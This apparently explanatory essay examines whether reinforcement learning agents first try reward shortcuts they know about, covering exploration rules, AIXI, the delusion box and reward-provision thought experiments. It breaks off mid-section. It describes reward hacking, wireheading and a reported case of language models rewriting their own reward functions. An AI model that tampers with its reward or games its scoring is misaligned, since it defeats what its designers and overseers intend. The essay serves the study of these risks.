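# Whether reinforcement learning agents explore reward shortcuts they know about but have not tried

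## The question and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. A learning rule then adjusts the agent so that high rewards become more common. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play Go and control robots, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

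A reward only stands in for what the designers want, so an agent may come across a reward shortcut, meaning any way of getting high reward without doing what the designers meant to encourage. It is fairly easy to explain why an agent repeats a shortcut that has already earned it high reward, but harder to explain why an agent that knows of a shortcut would use it for the first time.

Suppose a person is training a robot to put rubbish in a bin. Whenever a piece of rubbish goes in, the person presses a button on the wall, which sends the robot a reward. The robot gets good at the job and also learns that pressing the button causes the reward. It could reach the button but has never pressed it. What would make it press the button the first time? Turner (2022) used a similar case in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on what reward does to an agent.

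### How reward changes an agent

The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions, or the probabilities it gives to them. Many agents also keep value estimates, which are learned predictions of how much future reward follows from a state, an action or a plan; the component that produces them is the value function. When a reward r arrives, the agent compares it with the estimate V that it held beforehand. The difference is the reward prediction error, and in the simplest case the agent moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards what happened:

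δ = r − V

V ← V + αδ

Suppose the robot's estimate for binning a can starts at 0, the reward is 1 and α is 0.1. The first success produces an error of 1 and raises the estimate to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.9 and raises it to 0.19. After fifty successes the estimate is about 0.995, so close to the actual reward that another success barely changes it.

Rewards often come several steps after the action that led to them. Temporal-difference learning therefore counts the value of the next state as part of what the agent has just received, so the error becomes δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Value then spreads backwards, from dropping the can to carrying it, and from carrying it to picking it up.

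The idea that errors drive learning came from experiments on animals. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) describe how the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that one cue predicted an outcome, then added a second cue. The rats learned nothing new from the second cue, although the outcome followed it every time, because the first cue already led them to expect the outcome. Psychologists call this blocking. In the 1990s, Schultz, Dayan and Montague found that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques fired much as a reward prediction error would require, which is why neuroscientists and engineers now share the term. Dudhabhate and Costa also list later findings that the simple prediction-error account cannot explain.

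An error determines how large a change the learner makes, but not what it changes. Just before the reward arrived, the robot had classified an object as rubbish, chosen a grip and steered towards the bin, and it may also have registered the person's hand moving to the wall. Credit assignment determines which of these to strengthen. The update then alters the policy, the value estimates or both.

Policy-gradient methods, which are common in language model training, can work without value estimates. The agent makes an attempt and receives a reward r, which the method compares with a baseline b. The method then adjusts the probability of the actions the agent took in proportion to r − b, so actions from an attempt that scores above the baseline become more likely.

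With either sort of method, an action that the agent has never taken has never earned a reward, and so has never produced an error of its own. The robot's tendency to press the button is whatever it was at the start, plus whatever has spilled over from training on other actions. (Some always does, since neural networks generalise. A robot that has learned to reach for cans has learned something about reaching for buttons.)

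### Agents that plan and agents that do not

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what will happen, but not how good it would be. A model-based agent plans by using its world model to predict where each available action would lead, then comparing the outcomes. A model-free agent chooses actions using learned values or action probabilities, without predicting where they would lead.

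*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes psychologists' standard test for telling planning from model-free behaviour. An animal learns to press two levers that deliver pellets of different flavours. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers, and later lets the animal press the levers again without delivering any pellets. An animal that plans will favour the lever whose pellets it still likes. An animal that relies on model-free values will treat the levers alike, because it has had no new experience at the levers to change those values. Real animals pass the test early in training but can start to fail it after a lot of practice. An agent can evidently learn something new about an outcome without changing its habits.

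A model-based robot can predict the reward from pressing the button, but whether it presses depends on how its planner uses that prediction. One design adds up the predicted rewards along each path. Another uses a learned value function to score the predicted situation. Byrnes, who writes about brain-like artificial intelligence, describes the second kind in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. His agent has a separate world model and value function, and it cannot query the true reward function about hypothetical situations. It learns what is rewarding only from rewards it actually receives. Such a robot may predict the consequences of a press perfectly and still need its value function to score them, even though that function was trained on experience in which the robot never pressed the button.

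### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

There are several sorts of reward shortcut, and the literature uses the names for them loosely.

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored without changing the scoring system. For example, the robot could tip out the bin and put the same rubbish back in. The person would press the button again, and the button, the wire and the rule for pressing would all work as designed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes hacks that exploit a flawed reward signal from those that exploit bugs or gaps in the environment, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy.

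Reward tampering means changing the reward function, its inputs or the channel that delivers the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own, replacing its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a real but milder case, in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in fewer than 1% of attempts, and after a curriculum that ordinary training might never resemble.

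Wireheading means acting directly on one's own reward signal. The term comes from experiments on animals. In 1954, Olds and Milner implanted electrodes in a part of rats' brains that handles reward and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats kept pressing it and neglected food and sleep. In machines, wireheading is a form of reward tampering. For example, a robot that presses the button that delivers its reward is wireheading, because it has taken over the channel through which its reward arrives.

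Sources draw these lines differently. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming a reward function from their definition of tampering, whereas *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) counts wireheading as one kind of reward hacking. That paper still gives a good reason to keep the terms separate, which is that the two problems need different remedies. A better scoring rule would stop the robot from recycling its rubbish, but the button would still have to be put out of the robot's control.

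*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes exploiting rewards during training from similar behaviour in deployment, when people are using the finished system. The distinction matters because pressing the button during training changes the robot's weights. If the weights are frozen in deployment, pressing it may reveal a tendency the robot learned in training but cannot strengthen that tendency.

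### What it means to know about a shortcut

An agent may be unaware of a shortcut, like a robot that has never connected the button with anything. It may be aware of the shortcut but not have tried it, like the robot in the example. Or it may have tried the shortcut, in which case reward has followed the press and the learning rule could use that reward to update the agent. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes compares the last two cases to a person who has heard of an addictive drug and a person who has taken it.

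"Aware" can mean several things. Someone who says that the robot knows about the button might mean that its world model represents the fact that a reward arrives when the button goes down. They might mean that the robot has a high value estimate for the plan of pressing it. With a language model, they might mean only that it can produce the sentence "pressing the button gives reward" when asked. Any of these can be present without the others. A robot that once knocked the button with its elbow could have a high value estimate for doing it again and no representation of why. A language model could explain the button fluently in one conversation and act in the next as if it had no information about it.

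Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured a split of this kind in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They put Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized language model from Google, in an imaginary room of buttons with unknown payoffs and asked it to apply a standard exploration rule. The rule scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for having been pressed seldom or never. The model wrote out the rule, computed the scores and then chose. Its written reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet even when the reasoning was right, the model chose the best of the buttons it had already pressed 58% of the time, and the button it had just computed to be best only 21% of the time. On the researchers' definitions, those two choices can differ only when the best button has never been pressed, so the model was identifying an untried button as best and then pressing a different one. When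 the researchers had it try every button at the outset, it came close to matching the rule. They expected larger models to behave in the same way but did not test any, and Gemma2 is well behind the models of late 2026.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same split inside a model in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text maze, where it had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read information off a model's internal activity. When the model had to act before reasoning, the probes identified with 100% accuracy whether it was carrying the key, but its moves were often poor given its decoded beliefs and inferred preferences. Letting it reason first cut the average shortfall by this standard from 0.467 to 0.268 on their scale, even though its decoded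 beliefs about its location became vaguer. In three failures they single out, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

The exact size of that gap is doubtful, because the researchers had to infer the model's preferences from its behaviour. Before reasoning, those inferred preferences predicted only 29.2% of its moves in held-out maze positions, where a random guess among four directions would get 25%. The result with the walls is harder to explain away. It also involves no unusual incentive, and the model's actions still do not match its report. That is reason enough not to treat a model's correct statement about a reward as evidence that the model will act on it.

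### Three routes to a first press

Now suppose the robot does press the button. The press may be an accidental trial, which results from random variation and requires no knowledge of the button. For example, the robot's arm might swing wide while reaching for a can, or its policy might give every movement some small probability and happen to select this one.

In an exploratory trial, the agent takes the shortcut because it hasn't tried it before or is uncertain of the result. Some learning rules add a bonus for such actions. To explore in this way, the robot must register the button as an available option, but it doesn't need to predict a reward from pressing it.

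A planned trial happens because the agent predicts the outcome of pressing the button and its value function or planning rule scores that outcome highly. This is the only kind of trial that happens because the agent knows that the button causes reward.

The routes can mix, so that the idea comes by accident but the press is planned. A language model that reasons in text before acting may mention the button in one attempt out of a thousand, only because it picks its words with some randomness, and then act on that thought by deliberately pressing it. However the first press happens, if it occurs during training and the reward arrives, the learning rule treats it like any other rewarded action.

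Researchers disagree about the planned trial. On one view, the robot is a reward maximiser and presses the button once it can predict the reward. Everitt and colleagues reason this way about agents that optimise the reward they observe, since tampering can raise that reward.

The opposing view is that a trained agent acts on the values that past rewards have built into it, and that the robot's values formed before it ever touched the button. Turner therefore expects a robot that has been rewarded for binning rubbish to keep doing so, even when it could press the button.

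## How exploration rules treat an option that has never been tried

Whether the robot sticks to binning depends partly on its exploration rule, the part of a learning algorithm that makes an agent try something other than what has worked best so far. Most exploration rules come from research on bandit problems, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. In these problems, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and can learn about a machine only by playing it, so trying a new one means playing the best machine found so far less often.

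The robot's problem fits this form if it has only three actions. Binning a piece of rubbish pays 0.6, sweeping the floor pays 0.5, and pressing the button pays 1.0, the highest reward available. The payoffs never vary. The robot has binned and swept often enough to estimate both payoffs accurately, but it has never pressed the button.

### Greedy choice and starting values

The simplest rule is greedy choice. If Q(a) is the robot's value estimate for action a, the robot takes the action with the highest estimate:

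a = argmax Q(a)

The untried button needs an estimate too, and programmers often set it to 0. The robot then compares 0.6, 0.5 and 0, and bins the rubbish. That updates its estimate for binning and leaves the button's at 0, so it makes the same comparison at every later step and never presses the button. (Had all three estimates started at 0 on the robot's first day, it would have broken the tie at random and might have begun with the button by luck.)

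The button's 0 is only a default, but it has the same effect as a low estimate. *Reinforcement Learning and Bandits for Speech and Language Processing* (2022) points out that rewarded actions soon look better than those still at zero, which discourages exploration. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes a related failure, in which early bad luck makes the best action look poor and leaves it "starved of data".

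If the default estimate is 1, the robot presses the button at once, as it would with any default above 0.6. The reward is 1, which matches the estimate, so there is no prediction error and the robot keeps pressing. If the reward were only 0.2, each press would lower the estimate until binning had the higher estimate again.

Engineers call this method optimistic initial values. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) cites a proof that sufficiently high starting values lead Q-learning, a standard way of learning such estimates, to a near-optimal solution. Values set much too high take a long time to correct, according to the same paper. The high starting value contains no information about the button, since the robot would give the same value to any other untried action, such as knocking over the bin.

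### Random deviations

Epsilon-greedy choice adds some randomness. With probability 1 − ε the robot takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it picks one of its actions at random. If ε is 0.05 and there are three actions, the chance of pressing the button at any step is

0.05 × 1/3 = 1/60

The robot therefore first presses the button after about 60 steps on average, and the chance that it still has not done so after 300 steps is under 1%. This trial is accidental, because the robot would press the button at the same rate if the button gave no reward or if the robot knew nothing about it, provided that pressing was among its actions.

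Whether one press changes the robot's behaviour depends on how it updates its estimate of the button's value. If the estimate is the average of the rewards received, a single press raises it from 0 to 1, and the robot then presses the button whenever it chooses greedily. If each update moves the estimate only a tenth of the way towards the reward, the robot needs nine presses to raise it above 0.6, which takes about 540 steps if all nine are accidental.

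Under Boltzmann exploration, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), where Q(a) is the action's estimated value and τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1 and an estimate of 0 for the button, the robot presses it about once in 550 steps. If something raised the estimate to 0.9 before the first press, the robot would press the button about 94% of the time. Information about the button can therefore affect the first press, as long as it changes the estimate.

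A policy-gradient learner samples its actions from its policy and has no separate exploration rule. Each update that makes binning more likely also makes the other actions less likely, including pressing the button. If updates keep favoring binning, an accidental press becomes less likely the longer the robot goes without one. Language models are in a similar position. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe that all the randomness in the standard formulation of language models' training lies in how the model picks its next token, a word or piece of a word.

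### Bonuses for what is new or uncertain

Upper confidence bound rules, or UCB rules, send the agent to uncertain options on purpose. The version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds a bonus to each estimate and takes the action with the highest total:

a = argmax [ Q(a) + √(2 ln t / N(a)) ]

Here t is the number of steps so far and N(a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a. At step 100, an action taken 50 times gets a bonus of 0.43 and an action taken once gets a bonus of 3.03. For an action never taken, N(a) is 0 and the formula would divide by zero. The usual convention treats the bonus as infinite, so the robot presses the button at its first opportunity. (Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 to apply a rule of this kind.)

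According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent with optimistic starting values assumes that an unvisited option gives the best outcome, while an agent with a UCB rule bases its assumption on the largest reward that is statistically possible. The UCB bonus for an action shrinks as the agent gathers evidence, but it never disappears for good, because the total number of steps, t, keeps growing while the number of times the action has been tried, N(a), stays fixed whenever the agent neglects it.

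Researchers judge these rules by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best action. UCB's regret grows with the logarithm of time. With a fixed ε, epsilon-greedy's regret grows in proportion to time, because the agent never stops making random choices. Even after the robot has settled on the button, it would lose an average of 0.015 per step by binning and sweeping at random. But regret is calculated from the reward the robot receives, whatever the designers wanted. A robot that always bins therefore adds 0.4 to its regret at every step, and the rule with the best guarantee is one that finds the shortcut quickly.

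Other methods add a bonus to the reward itself. A common count-based form is

r⁺ = r + β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and β sets the size of the bonus. Since the bonus is part of the reward, temporal-difference learning spreads its value back to earlier steps, and the robot can learn to head for parts of the room it has seldom visited. But a model-free robot receives the bonus only when it gets there. The bonus for a first press cannot cause that press, though a bonus for standing in the unfamiliar corner by the wall may bring the robot close enough for an accident.

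A planning agent can count the exploration bonus before it tries an action. The survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore mentions an early example in Dyna, a system Richard Sutton described in 1990. Dyna learns partly from experience simulated with its world model, and one version adds κ√n to the predicted reward for an action it has not taken for n steps. If the robot's model predicts 0 for the button and κ is 0.01, the bonus overtakes the 0.6 from binning after 3,600 steps, ignoring any effect of the bonus on other actions. The robot then tries the button.

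Visit counts are a crude measure of how much is left to learn. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces Inq, an idealised agent that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. If the robot worked this way, telling it what the button did would remove a reason to press it, because once the robot was certain, a press would teach it nothing. A UCB rule would still send the robot to the button, because its count of presses would be 0 no matter how much it had been told.

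### Thompson sampling and the effect of being told

Thompson sampling shows more exactly how an agent's knowledge affects its choices. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, trace it to a 1933 proposal for dividing effort between two treatments in clinical trials. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the average reward of each action. At each step it draws one value from every distribution, takes the action with the highest draw, and updates the distribution for that action only. The agent therefore chooses each action with a probability equal to the chance, given what it knows, that the action is the best one.

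Russo and colleagues give an example with three actions that each yield a reward of 1 or 0. The agent has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third five times, with two successes. A greedy agent would keep choosing the first more or less forever. Epsilon-greedy would try the second as often as the third in its random trials, even though the second is almost certainly worse than the first and the third might be better. Thompson sampling picks the first about 82% of the time, the third about 18% and the second almost never.

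Now give the robot a distribution for binning with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.05, and one for the button with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2. It has no particular reason to think the button pays, but it is unsure. Both distributions are normal, and sweeping can be left out because it hardly changes the result. The probability that the draw for the button beats the draw for binning is

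Φ( (0.3 − 0.6) / √(0.05² + 0.2²) ) = Φ(−1.46) ≈ 0.07

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The robot presses the button on about 7% of its choices until it learns the result. More practice at binning would barely lower that figure, because practice narrows the distribution for binning and leaves the one for the button as wide as before. Within fifty choices a first press is about 97% likely.

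Suppose someone then tells the robot, before it has pressed anything, that the button gives a high reward, and this raises the robot's mean estimate of that reward to 0.9. The calculation is the same with the sign reversed, and the robot now presses the button on about 93% of its choices. This change comes entirely from the starting distribution, because the robot has gained no new experience.

Information can also make a press less likely. If the robot learned from a reliable source that the button gives a reward of 0.3, and its standard deviation fell to 0.02, the chance of a press would drop to about one in a hundred million. A press is mostly a planned trial when the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.2, since even a greedy robot would choose the option with the higher mean, but it is purely exploratory when the mean is 0.3.

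*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) examines how much the starting distribution, or prior, matters in general, and *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) summarises its bounds. If an agent gives prior probability p to the true state of affairs and makes T choices, its regret is at most of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is large enough. Raising p from 1% to 99% shrinks the bound about a hundredfold, leaving constants aside. These are upper limits, so an agent with a small p may do much better than its bound. If p is 0, however, no evidence can raise it, because Bayesian updating leaves a zero probability at zero. A robot that has ruled out any reward from the button will therefore never press it to get that reward.

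All of these figures are based on the assumption that the reports the robot receives change the distribution it draws from. A Thompson sampler's distribution is about reward, so a believable report about reward directly updates it. An agent with a separate world model and value function may update its world model on the same report without changing its value function.

### Shortcuts that take several steps

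A single press is an easy shortcut to find by accident. Suppose instead that the robot must take down a panel and connect the right wires, which requires five exact steps with ten possible actions at each. Suppose too that none of the five is what it would normally do. If ε is 0.1, its chance of taking the right action at one step is 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01, and its chance of taking all five in a row is

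0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or 1 in 10 billion. A simulated robot making a thousand attempts a second would need almost four months on average.

The estimate depends heavily on how much of the shortcut overlaps with ordinary behaviour. If the robot's usual policy already takes three of the five steps, it gets each of those right with probability 0.91, and the chance of completing the whole sequence rises to about 1 in 13,000. An agent is therefore much more likely to stumble on a long shortcut if the early steps are ones it already takes.

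Otherwise something has to guide the robot along the way, such as a smaller reward for each step or a novelty bonus for each new situation. Optimistic starting values can also guide it if they apply in every state, because whenever the robot has tried some actions in a state, the untried ones look better. Russo and colleagues give a related example of a commuter looking for the quickest way to work. She cannot try every route, because the number of possible routes generally grows exponentially with the size of the road network, but by timing each stretch of road she learns about every route that uses it.

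Thompson sampling can also lead an agent to try a sequence of steps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe a version in which the agent samples a complete hypothesis about its environment and acts as if it were true for a stretch of time. If the robot assigns 7% probability to a hypothesis in which the rewired panel gives the most reward, it has about a 7% chance of setting out to do all five steps in order. This chance is far higher than 1 in 10 billion because the robot has a specific idea of the sequence, which a person could provide by describing it.

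### Estimates for actions a network has never taken

So far the robot has kept a separate estimate for each action, as in a table. A neural network computes its estimates from a description of the situation and the action, using weights that all the actions share. Training it on binning can therefore change its estimate for the button.

A model with two weights is enough to show how. One weight, w₁, counts when an action involves raising an arm, and the other, w₂, counts when it involves handling rubbish. Binning does both, sweeping only the second, and pressing the button only the first. To fit the rewards the robot has received, the weights must satisfy

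w₁ + w₂ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.5

which makes w₁ equal to 0.1. The estimate for the button is then 0.1, although the robot has never pressed it. It comes entirely from a resemblance to binning.

This also undoes the optimistic start. In a table, a starting value of 1 for the button would stay at 1 until the robot pressed it. Here the two equations determine both weights regardless of their starting values, so training on binning and sweeping brings the button's estimate to 0.1 before the robot ever presses it. The same training would constrain a larger network less, so it might keep some of the optimism, but it isn't guaranteed to.

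Resemblance can also raise an estimate. If the robot had earned 0.9 by pressing some other button, a network might immediately give this one a high value, and a greedy robot would press it without any randomness and without knowing that it delivers reward. Designers also can't rely on counts to identify what is new, because a robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice. They often measure unfamiliarity instead, for example by how badly a second network predicts something about the current image, so how new the button seems depends on how that second network generalises.

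### What the convergence theorems assume

Reinforcement learning has theorems which state that an agent will eventually learn the best policy, and it is tempting to conclude from them that the robot will eventually find the button. The best-known theorem concerns Q-learning, which keeps an estimate for each pair of a state s and an action a, and updates it after every step:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) ]

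The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. In a finite problem, these estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1 if, for every pair, the step sizes α satisfy

Σα = ∞ and Σα² < ∞

The first condition keeps the steps large enough in total to overcome any starting value. The second makes them shrink enough for the estimates to settle.

*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that the first condition also requires the agent to visit every state-action pair infinitely often. The sum for the button includes only the steps at which the robot presses it, and each step size is at most 1, so a finite number of presses cannot give the infinite sum the condition requires. The theorem therefore assumes that the robot presses the button infinitely often and cannot be used to show that the robot will ever press it, which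 matters to Turner's argument about what trained agents want.

*Robbins-Monro conditions for persistent exploration learning strategies* (2018) allows exploration to fade over time, provided it doesn't fade too fast. If ε at step t is 1/t, the expected number of random presses grows without limit but reaches only about five after a million steps. If ε is 1/t², the expected total over all time is only 0.55, and a robot whose value estimate for the button starts at 0 has about a 54% chance of never pressing it.

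Fixed randomness does not always ensure that an agent tries every option either. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) assumes that the environment contains no traps, which are groups of states the agent cannot leave. An epsilon-greedy agent that entered a trap would stay there forever, so it would visit everything outside the trap only a finite number of times. Suppose the robot has a fourth action, driving down the stairs, which wrecks it. Epsilon-greedy is as likely to choose the stairs as the button, so the robot has an even chance of destroying itself before its first press.

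In a simulator, engineers can undo each accident by restarting the robot. Much of the theory makes every mistake recoverable by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which Cohen and colleagues define as every state being reachable from every other under a suitable policy.

### Trying everything where mistakes can be permanent

Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption. Their agents act in environments that never restart and may follow any computable probability distribution. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value attainable from its situation at the time. This standard is weak in one respect, because an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal once it does as well as any agent could there.

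Even so, the agent provably has to try everything. With probability 1, it carries out every computable plan of any fixed length infinitely often from any situation that keeps recurring. If it stopped after n attempts at a plan, there would be a computable environment that matches everything it has seen and in which attempt n + 1 would bring maximum reward forever. An agent that must do well in every computable environment therefore has to try again.

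From there the main result takes one more step. Suppose that some recurring situation always offers the agent a plan with at least a probability p of destroying it. After n separate attempts, its chance of having survived is at most

(1 − p)ⁿ

which goes to zero. With p at one in a thousand, the chance of surviving ten thousand attempts is less than 1 in 20,000. The agent can escape only if such opportunities stop arising, and Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that position incapacitated, since a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker version for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

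The theorem covers any event, so it applies to both the robot's button and the five-step rewiring. An agent of this kind eventually takes a shortcut or loses access to it, whether or not anyone has told the agent about it.

Cohen and colleagues' proof assumes that no sequence of actions leads to near-maximum reward forever, which they call the No Heaven assumption. A button that gives the maximum reward of 1.0 at every press would violate this assumption. But while the button stays within reach, the best attainable value is 1, and a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must still approach that value. In the three-action example, it can do so only by pressing the button.

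This result holds in the limit of infinite time, for idealised agents that treat every computable environment as possible, so it reveals little about when a real robot would press, or whether it would do so within its working life. Ordinary rules do not explore that thoroughly. Cohen and colleagues point out that epsilon-greedy with ε = 1/t can miss features of an environment that appear less and less often, and that UCB rules have no obvious extension to environments this general. The theorem does rule out an agent that is sure to find the best policy in every environment and also sure never to try some accessible action. Cohen and colleagues' own proposal gives up the guarantee of optimality and leaves exploration to a trusted mentor.

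Giving up that guarantee can be rational. As a child, one of the three wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

In one worked example, an agent that maximises expected reward explores once and then stops. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 25% chance that it gives 1 from the first step and a 50% chance that it never does. With future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, trying the uncertain action once at the start and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent has good reason to explore early.

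If the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the action will ever give one falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent returns to the safe reward of 0.5. It gets no further evidence about the other action, so its reason to avoid that action never weakens. A robot that reasoned this way and pressed a disconnected button at step 100 would never press it again, even if someone connected it the next day.

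## What a planner does when it can predict reward from a shortcut

The agent in that example calculated how much reward each course of action would bring and took the best one. It explored without a bonus or random choices. For such an agent, predicting reward from a shortcut can be enough to make it take the shortcut for the first time.

Such an agent compares whole plans. A plan π can contain conditions, such as "press the button once, and go back to binning if nothing happens". The agent picks

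π* = argmax E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ | h, π ]

where h is everything it has done and observed so far, m is the number of steps it plans for, and E is the average over the futures that its world model predicts. Each r is a reward the agent will observe, meaning the number that arrives through its reward channel, however it got there.

The agent can apply the formula to a plan it has never tried. Suppose the robot has watched the person press the button a thousand times, with a reward following each press, and its world model predicts that pressing the button with its own gripper would have the same effect. It expects a total reward of 60 from binning and 100 from pressing over the next 100 steps, so it presses the button at the first opportunity. A model-free robot with a separate estimate for each action could have watched the same presses without changing its estimate for pressing the button.

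The planner may be unsure which of several world models is right. It then gives each model ν a probability w(ν) and averages over them:

value of π = Σ w(ν) V(ν, π)

where V(ν, π) is the total reward the plan would bring if ν were correct.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced the idealised version of this planner, called AIXI, in 2000. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible world model and gives each one a starting weight in proportion to

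2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, and environments that fit the agent's observations badly lose weight as evidence comes in. The full decision formula, which *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes out, alternates between averaging over what the agent might observe next and choosing its best action in response, up to the end of its lifetime. AIXI's plans therefore take account of what it would learn along the way.

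AIXI can be confident about the result of an action it has never taken because it assigns higher probability to environments with shorter programs. Suppose a robot running AIXI has seen humans press a reward button but has never pressed it itself. Two environments fit what it has seen. In the first, reward arrives whenever the button is pressed. In the second, it arrives only when a human finger presses the button, so the program needs extra code to recognise fingers. If that code takes ten bits, AIXI considers the second environment about a thousand times less likely than the first and predicts that it will get reward if it presses the button.

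AIXI doesn't need an exploration bonus either. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), an action that reduces AIXI's uncertainty already has a higher expected reward, because the agent can make better choices afterwards. No other agent earns more on average across all computable environments with these weights, though another agent may earn more in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and Hutter himself, in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), describes it as more a theory or definition than an algorithm.

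Even AIXI may never press the button, depending on its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent strongly believes that departing from some fixed policy will end all reward. If that policy is binning rubbish, AIXI keeps binning and never gets the evidence that would correct its belief. *AIXIjs* (2017) states more generally that for any computable policy, there is a prior that makes following it the best choice as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some small amount. So a false prediction about reward can keep a planner away from a shortcut as effectively as not knowing about it.

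### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could control their own inputs. They split the world into an inner environment and a "delusion box", which every observation from the inner environment passes through before it reaches the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes observations on unchanged.

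For a reinforcement learning agent, the observation includes the reward. The agent can therefore program the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously allows the agent to earn the maximum honestly if there is no box. The agent must therefore be using the box by the time

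P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns a reward of 0.6, this threshold is about 71%, though the robot may well switch at a lower probability. If it knows that honest work yields 0.6 whether or not the box exists, a probability above 60% is enough, and if it can return to work after a failed attempt, a much lower probability is enough.

In a footnote, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that P is as high as their argument needs. Hibbard gives a similar account in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where exploration pushes P towards 1 until the agent prefers the box. The argument therefore shows what an agent does once it believes in the box, but not whether it got that belief by inference or by using the box. Ring and Orseau also present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs.

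They also consider three agents that don't maximise reward. One is a goal-seeking agent, which gets utility, the score it tries to maximise, once its observations match a goal. That utility halves with every step it takes. The agent can program the box to show it the matching observations. For example, a robot whose goal was to see a clean floor could show itself a picture of one. If reaching the goal takes ten steps without the box and three with it, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(3−10), which is under 1%.

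A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly, so it programs the box to produce something easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent gets utility from ruling out possible environments. Ring and Orseau conclude that it would not use the box constantly, because the box would only show it what the agent itself had programmed. But even an agent with no interest in reward might use the box once to find out whether it works.

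Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, says the delusion box is precisely analogous to the original wireheading experiments if the agent is a reinforcement learner. Like a rat pressing its lever, the agent acts to raise its own reward directly. The analogy is looser for the other agents because they have no reward signal, though Hibbard still considers the box a natural extension of the idea. He was defending agents whose utility is defined in terms of their model of the world, and had given examples of such agents that choose not to delude themselves. The analogy covers the effect of the action but not what first leads to it, since a rat can learn what the lever does by pressing it, whereas the planner can use the box for the first time because it predicts the result.

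### The camera and the sheet of paper

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) explains how an agent might come to suspect that a shortcut exists, and why it would check. Cohen goes through the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

In a thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the display, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers want the agent to raise the number by improving the world.

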